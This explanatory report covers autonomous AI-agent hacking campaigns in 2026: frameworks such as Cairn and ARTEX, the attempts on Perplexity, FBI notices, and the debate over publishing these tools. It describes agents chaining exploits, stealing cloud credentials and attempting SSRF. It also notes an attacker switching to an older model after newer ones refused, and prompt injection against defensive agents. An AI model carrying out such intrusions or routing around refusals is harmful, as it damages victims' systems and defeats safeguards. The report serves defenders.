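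Amazon's case seems to contradict this, since the agents found and exploited a flaw that had no fix. Amazon is highly confident that it was a zero-day, because its analysts found no earlier fix, warning or mention of it in any vulnerability database. They can't rule out that someone knew about it privately. The program's maintainers have since fixed the flaw, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 23 November, so it was almost certainly real.

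Both findings can be true, because a newly discovered flaw can be simple. The flaw in MONAI Label was a path traversal, which lets an attacker trick a program into using files outside the folder meant for it. Security testers have checked for this kind of mistake for decades. The agents found a new example in a specialized program that probably few people had examined closely.

Some of the flaws in Unit 42's study may have been new in the same sense. At the teachers' union, for instance, the agents got in through a flaw in how the system created accounts. If that flaw was in software written for the union, it may never have appeared in a public database. People usually reserve "zero-day" for flaws in products that many organizations use, so a new flaw in one organization's own website attracts less attention.

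Amazon's case weakens one part of Unit 42's advice. Installing updates promptly protects against known flaws, but it can't help before an update exists. If agents can cheaply check thousands of little-known programs for ordinary mistakes, more attacks will uncover more zero-days even if the agents never become more sophisticated. But one success in one program doesn't show how often this would work.

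Gambit's findings are also hard to reconcile with "not complexity". In one completed project, Cairn's agents linked about ten weaknesses to get from a login page to full control of the server, and then to control of the machine that ran the victim's blog. Each weakness was ordinary, and a skilled person could have done the same. But linking that many takes patience and some judgment, and the agents chose the route as they went.

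Sam Rubin, a Unit 42 leader and senior vice president at its owner, Palo Alto Networks, called the change "a generational shift in cybersecurity" at a briefing that CyberScoop covered. He was drawing partly on internal tests of frontier models, whereas the 25 operations used cheaper ones. Palo Alto Networks also sells defenses against such attacks, which is a reason to discount his claim a little.

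### What the exposed servers leave out

Gambit, NorForge, Amazon and Perplexity all learned much of what they know because attackers had left something open. Researchers learned of the earlier campaign, in which an attacker directed an agent through Telegram, the same way. Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack* says they saw it only because of "one careless mistake". Bot Mutiny mentions an attacker who targeted South Korean banks and whose open folders contained session histories from Claude Code.

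Careless attackers are easier to study than careful ones, so the known cases may leave out the most skilled groups and understate what agents can achieve. Snorre found no obvious state-sponsored activity on the open panels and supposes that such groups know how to secure a dashboard. But Amazon's open server apparently belonged to a China-linked group interested in universities, so some attackers of that kind are careless too.

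Researchers are also more likely to find large operations. Someone who runs 14 panels is more likely to leave one open, while someone who attacks a single company from one well-protected server may never appear in a study. This could make agent attacks look more like mass production than they are. Researchers also have more reason to publish a report about a server full of stolen cards than about a server where every attack failed.

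The Telegram campaign had a confirmed success rate of less than 1%, well below the high rates reported elsewhere. IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI enabled autonomous hacking campaign* reports that the attacker tried more than 460 targets, using both automated and manual methods, and that Unit 42 could confirm only three successes. The true number may be higher, because a break-in can succeed without leaving proof that outsiders can find.

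Evidence from victims doesn't depend on an attacker's mistake in the same way. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes how a person used AI agents to break into a company's network as part of a ransomware attack, in which criminals demand payment from the victim. Unit 42, which responded to the incident, estimates that such work would normally take human teams about two weeks. However, its information about the attacker's tools came from the attacker during ransom negotiations, when the attacker had a reason to seem formidable.

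None of these investigations can show what share of all attacks involves AI agents. Measuring that share would require finding out how intruders carried out a representative sample of break-ins, which can be hard because an agent running ordinary tools can leave much the same traces as a person.

### Was the attack on Perplexity among the first?

According to Faisal, Perplexity counts the attack among the first that a fully autonomous agent is known to have made on a large technology company. Faisal paraphrases the company without quoting it, so Perplexity's own wording may have been more careful. Taken as it stands, the claim is weak. Several well-documented attacks by AI agents began earlier:

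| Attack | Began, or first known | Made public |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Anthropic's Claude | September 2025 | November 2025 |
| Hugging Face | July 2026 | July 2026 |
| Online retailers (Gambit) | July 2026 | 22 September 2026 |
| Semiconductor, defense and civil society groups (Unit 42) | August 2026 | 12 November 2026 |
| East Asian universities (Amazon) | 8 September 2026 | 20 November 2026 |
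| More than 1,200 websites (Reuters and NorForge) | 25 September 2026 | October 2026 |
| Perplexity | 24 October 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

Anthropic's case is the hardest to reconcile with the claim. It came more than a year before the attack on Perplexity, and its roughly thirty targets included large technology companies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. A definition of "fully autonomous" strict enough to exclude the Claude campaign might exclude the Perplexity attack too, because its operator also set the goal, ran the servers and probably chose the companies.

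The Hugging Face attack fits the description better because it involved a technology company and nobody had told the agents to attack it. People could disagree about whether either Hugging Face or Perplexity counts as "major".

"Among the first" is vague, but it is defensible if it means the first year or so of such attacks. The Perplexity case is more unusual for its evidence, because Perplexity could compare its logs of the failed attempts on its systems with files from the attacker's server. Gambit and NorForge had evidence mostly from the attacker's side, which makes it harder to tell why a particular defense held.

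### Would stronger models do better?

When investigators have named the model used in a Cairn attack, it has usually been a fairly cheap one, such as a version of DeepSeek or GLM. Failures in these attacks are therefore weak evidence about the limits of the best models. In the ransomware case, the attacker claimed to have used frontier models, and the agents got through several layers of the company's defenses.

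According to CyberScoop, Unit 42 thinks AI has already shifted the balance of power towards attackers. It bases this partly on frontier models that developers still restricted to defensive work, so attackers did not have all of these models' abilities at the time.

Stronger models may also refuse to help attackers. Gambit's retail attacker ran Hermes on an older Claude model after newer ones had refused. Zorz reports that GLM and DeepSeek refused nothing in Unit 42's 25 operations, which may be one reason attackers choose them. Stolen Bedrock credentials might not have solved this problem for Perplexity's attacker, because a model can refuse a request no matter who pays for it.

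## What are companies, tool makers and governments doing about it?

Most of the official advice is for companies to do familiar things more thoroughly, such as cancelling leaked keys, giving each key fewer permissions and taking forgotten systems off the internet. The makers of two AI hacking frameworks have withdrawn them, but copies of both still circulate. Cairn's developer doesn't seem to have responded publicly to the attacks. The FBI issued notices about AI-driven intrusions on 13 November and 5 December 2026, and has announced no arrests.

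### Which defences fit which break-in?

The agents reportedly entered Company A with an old token that nobody had cancelled. ThreatRoundup recommends searching code, code history and shared drives for keys and passwords, and replacing any that turn up. But the token belonged to a customer, and if that customer had published it, Company A would not have found it by searching its own files. A company that issues tokens can also look for them in public code, and GitHub alerts some issuers when their tokens appear there.

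Some leaks won't be found in time, so what a stolen credential can do also matters. In its 5 December notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), the FBI asks organizations to replace permanent machine credentials with "short-lived tokens with tight, task-specific permissions". ("Super Intelligence" is the US government's new name for AI.) A token that expired after an hour would have been useless to an agent that found it in old code months later. A token that could read only one project wouldn't have given the agent administrator control of a workspace.

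Short credential lifetimes help less against SSRF, which the agents tried at Perplexity, because the AWS metadata service already issues temporary credentials and an agent could use one within seconds. The better defence is to stop servers that fetch links from reaching internal addresses, as Perplexity did. ThreatRoundup also advises AWS customers to require IMDSv2, the stricter version of the metadata service, on every machine they rent. That gives them a second barrier if a feature skips the address check.

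Company B's reported weakness was a demo system. The FBI asks organizations to list everything they have on the internet, including sales-support systems, old services, and applications that individual business units created. A demo could easily be missing from that list if a sales team set it up without telling the security staff. The FBI also advises fixing weaknesses on the path to important systems first, instead of following a general severity ranking. A flaw in a demo with invented customer data would rank low, but it becomes urgent if the demo holds real AWS keys. Companies can delete demos they no longer need and keep the others in a separate cloud account.

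Companies can limit the damage from a stolen key by blocking model use or watching for unusual activity. A company that doesn't use Bedrock can block all model requests from its AWS account, which would make its keys useless to someone who wants only the models. A company that does use Bedrock can set alerts for early signs of misuse. In one theft that Wiz followed, such an alert would have left four days to cancel the key.

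ThreatRoundup's last suggestion is to limit and watch new accounts that use throwaway email addresses and immediately send many API requests. At Perplexity, this would have been better suited to the November sweeps than to the light probing in October.

### What changes when the attacker doesn't stop?

Some attackers using ARTEX gained privileged access to an organization less than three hours after first targeting it. The FBI reported this in its notice of 13 November, which JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints in part. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) attributes the figure to Microsoft. Otto's *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools* (2026) notes that an FBI official repeated it in a video, but that the bureau didn't say how common such speed was.

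If an agent steals a working key at 6 p.m. on a Friday and the security team returns at 9 a.m. on Monday, the agent has 63 hours to use it. At the pace of the campaign with 276 follow-up tasks in 19.5 hours, it could create about 890 more tasks in that time. Human intruders also work at weekends, and large companies usually have staff on duty at night. Smaller companies often don't, so they are probably most at risk from an agent that works around the clock.

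Elastic's *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds* describes an intrusion with CyberStrikeAI, another AI penetration-testing framework. The burst of calls in the title was too fast for even someone watching the screen to interrupt, but the whole intrusion lasted 16 days and involved eight AWS identities in four accounts. A team that checked its logs every morning would have had many chances to notice the intruder.

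After studying the Cairn attacks on universities, Amazon urged companies to automate their security response, according to TECH+'s *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026). The FBI wants software to cancel compromised credentials and isolate affected systems automatically, and to have staff review those actions afterwards.

Letting software cancel a key by itself makes sense when a false alarm does less harm than a stolen key that works all night, which is usually true for one employee's key. But cancelling a key that a whole payment system depends on could shut down the business, and an attacker might trigger the cancellation on purpose. A company therefore has to decide beforehand which keys software may cancel. Countershift, a 90-day FBI campaign that began on 30 November, is partly about containing an intrusion without interrupting essential services.

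AI agents can do some defensive work that fixed rules can't. They can read alerts at any hour and connect accounts that look harmless separately, as Perplexity Computer reportedly did. But they can't make up for a missing permission check, because they read the logs only after the server has responded to a request.

A defensive agent also has to read text that attackers wrote, such as the links they submitted. The FBI warns that hidden instructions in outside material can trick an AI tool into taking unauthorized actions. It asks that any internal system that reads such material need a person's approval to make payments, alter records or change settings.

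That advice is hard to combine with automatic containment, because an agent that reads logs and can isolate a server is such a system. One way to follow both recommendations is to have a simple, fixed rule trigger containment while the agent investigates and proposes further steps. This is slower than letting the agent act alone, but it limits the harm a misleading line in a log can do.

The FBI also recommends automated testing, because occasional penetration tests measure only how well an organization resists attackers working at human speed. A company could run an agent against its own systems every night and perhaps find a forgotten key before an attacker does, though somebody would still have to fix what the agent found. Cairn's developer offers the tool for this kind of testing, which is one reason people disagree about whether to publish such tools.

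### Withdrawn tools and surviving copies

ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought CyberStrikeAI in late September 2026 and discontinued it about two months later because attackers were using it. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that the company permanently removed the project from GitHub. By then, users had made more than 1,300 forks, full copies of the code that their owners can change. Independent forks are still available, and ThreatBook has told users to question whether these copies are safe.

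ARTEX's author, who publishes as Autumn-27, put the tool on GitHub on 26 July and withdrew it around 8 October. In a statement, the author denied any connection with the attacks and said ARTEX was meant for learning, research and authorized testing. The FBI says attackers have misused the tool since at least August, so they started within about five weeks of its release.

ARTEX continued to circulate after the withdrawal. In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet. Some may have belonged to legitimate testers. Without an earlier count, we can't tell whether use was rising or falling. YAC News reports that the security company ReversingLabs sorted 184 samples into 11 families of forks, some with new names such as AntiFox. The FBI also mentions a paid edition, ARTEX PRO.

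One ready-made copy of ARTEX, downloaded about 9,000 times, contained a hidden backdoor that let outsiders control the computer running it. Between 2 and 4 November, 62 internet-facing installations were running this version. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that described the package, found no public report of anyone using the backdoor. The backdoor could also have harmed honest users, because a security tester's computer may hold a list of a client's weaknesses. Without an official version to download, users are more likely to end up with a copy like this.

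By 23 November, four security companies had documented attacks with Cairn in about two months, according to Zeljka Zorz, so its developer, oritera, has had time to respond. Her article quotes oritera's description of the project but no comment on the attacks, though oritera may have responded without the press reporting it. If oritera withdrew Cairn now, official updates would stop, but existing copies would keep working. Cairn's ideas have also spread to ARTEX, whose documentation cited Cairn as a design reference.

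### Should anyone publish such tools?

The main argument for publication is that defenders use these tools too. Snorre found many apparently legitimate "red team" operations (simulated attacks to test an organization's defences) on Cairn panels open to the internet. A small organization that can't pay human testers every month can use a free framework to do the automated testing that the FBI recommends.

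Critics can reply that defenders could get the same help from a company that checks its customers. That would keep the tool away from some criminals, but it would cost more and depend on how carefully the company checked. Snorre's finding is also only partly reassuring, because the testers had left their panels open and may have exposed their clients' weaknesses to strangers.

But publication also gives dangerous abilities to people who couldn't have built the tool, and warnings against unauthorized use haven't stopped them. The FBI said in a November notice that ARTEX lets attackers with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once. CSIRT Italia, Italy's national incident response team, warned that agentic tools make even attackers "with little structure" more effective.

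Supporters of publication can answer that the language model supplies most of the skill, as Cairn's contest result suggests, and that a capable group could soon build its own framework. That argument is weaker for less skilled people, many of whom can download and run a program they could never have written.

Open code also helps investigators, who can study it and learn what traces it leaves. The FBI's December notice lists signs of ARTEX, including the tool's name in some requests and files. Attackers can remove these signs, so this advantage may not last.

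Counting attacks can't settle the dispute, because nobody knows how many break-ins authorized testing has prevented. But the timing of the ARTEX case suggests that withdrawing a tool is a poor substitute for caution before releasing it. Once thousands of people have the code, the developer can do little more than stop improving it. A developer worried about misuse could instead release a new framework to known testers first, which would at least give defenders some time to prepare.

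### The two FBI notices

The notice of 13 November is a technical alert about ARTEX. It lists targets in ten sectors, including finance, government, healthcare and law, and takes most of its case details from security companies. It appeared during a series of outages at Microsoft, American banks and other organizations, but *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence that ARTEX had caused them.

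The notice of 5 December is public and covers the whole class of tools. It calls ARTEX "one example of a broader shift" towards largely automated attacks, and says the campaigns it describes go back to at least October. Both notices particularly address organizations with internet-facing applications, self-service portals, cloud systems, or systems they share with partners and suppliers. Perplexity and many other companies fit that description.

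According to the FBI, AI agents tend to make decisions quickly, immediately change a request that fails, and use newly found credentials. The last two signs are more informative than speed. The December notice also lists 102 network addresses that investigators have linked to attacks. Organizations should check these against current information before blocking any, because cloud companies reassign addresses and an innocent customer may now be using one.

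Constantin (2026) observes in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the notice names no victims. The notice's defensive measures are recommendations, so a company doesn't break any rule by ignoring them.

### Why does the FBI write "Super Intelligence"?

In the December notice, "Super Intelligence" or "SI" means AI. President Trump made it the federal government's preferred term in an order signed on 29 September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). On 6 December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that the term was still causing confusion and that some agencies still wrote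 "AI".

The FBI does not claim that criminals now have a "superintelligence" in the sense AI researchers usually mean, which is an intellect that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. The notice's title could mislead readers who know that meaning. The FBI's November notice was clearer, because it described ARTEX as a platform driven by a large language model.

### Have Amazon, model developers or the police responded to the Perplexity case?

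Neither ThreatRoundup's digest nor, it seems, the other coverage of the Perplexity case includes a statement from Amazon, a model developer or the police. Amazon has spoken openly about attacks its own analysts discovered. In its report on the universities, quoted by Constantin, it warned that "agentic offensive operations are already happening". Amazon may have helped Companies A and B privately, since the agents reportedly took AWS credentials from both. It is harder to ask the developers of the two models for comment while the models' names remain secret.

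The FBI issued its December notice three days after Perplexity's report but announced no arrests or charges and identified no culprits, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). The US cybersecurity agency CISA said that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The attacks targeted government bodies and critical infrastructure organizations, and there is no sign that the Perplexity case was among them.

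It isn't public whether Perplexity or the two other companies went to the police. The FBI asks victims to report early so that it can warn others and pursue the attackers. Perplexity warned the other two companies itself, but it can't force a hosting company to reveal who rented the attacker's server. If the operator did rent it, the police could seek a court order for the rental records.
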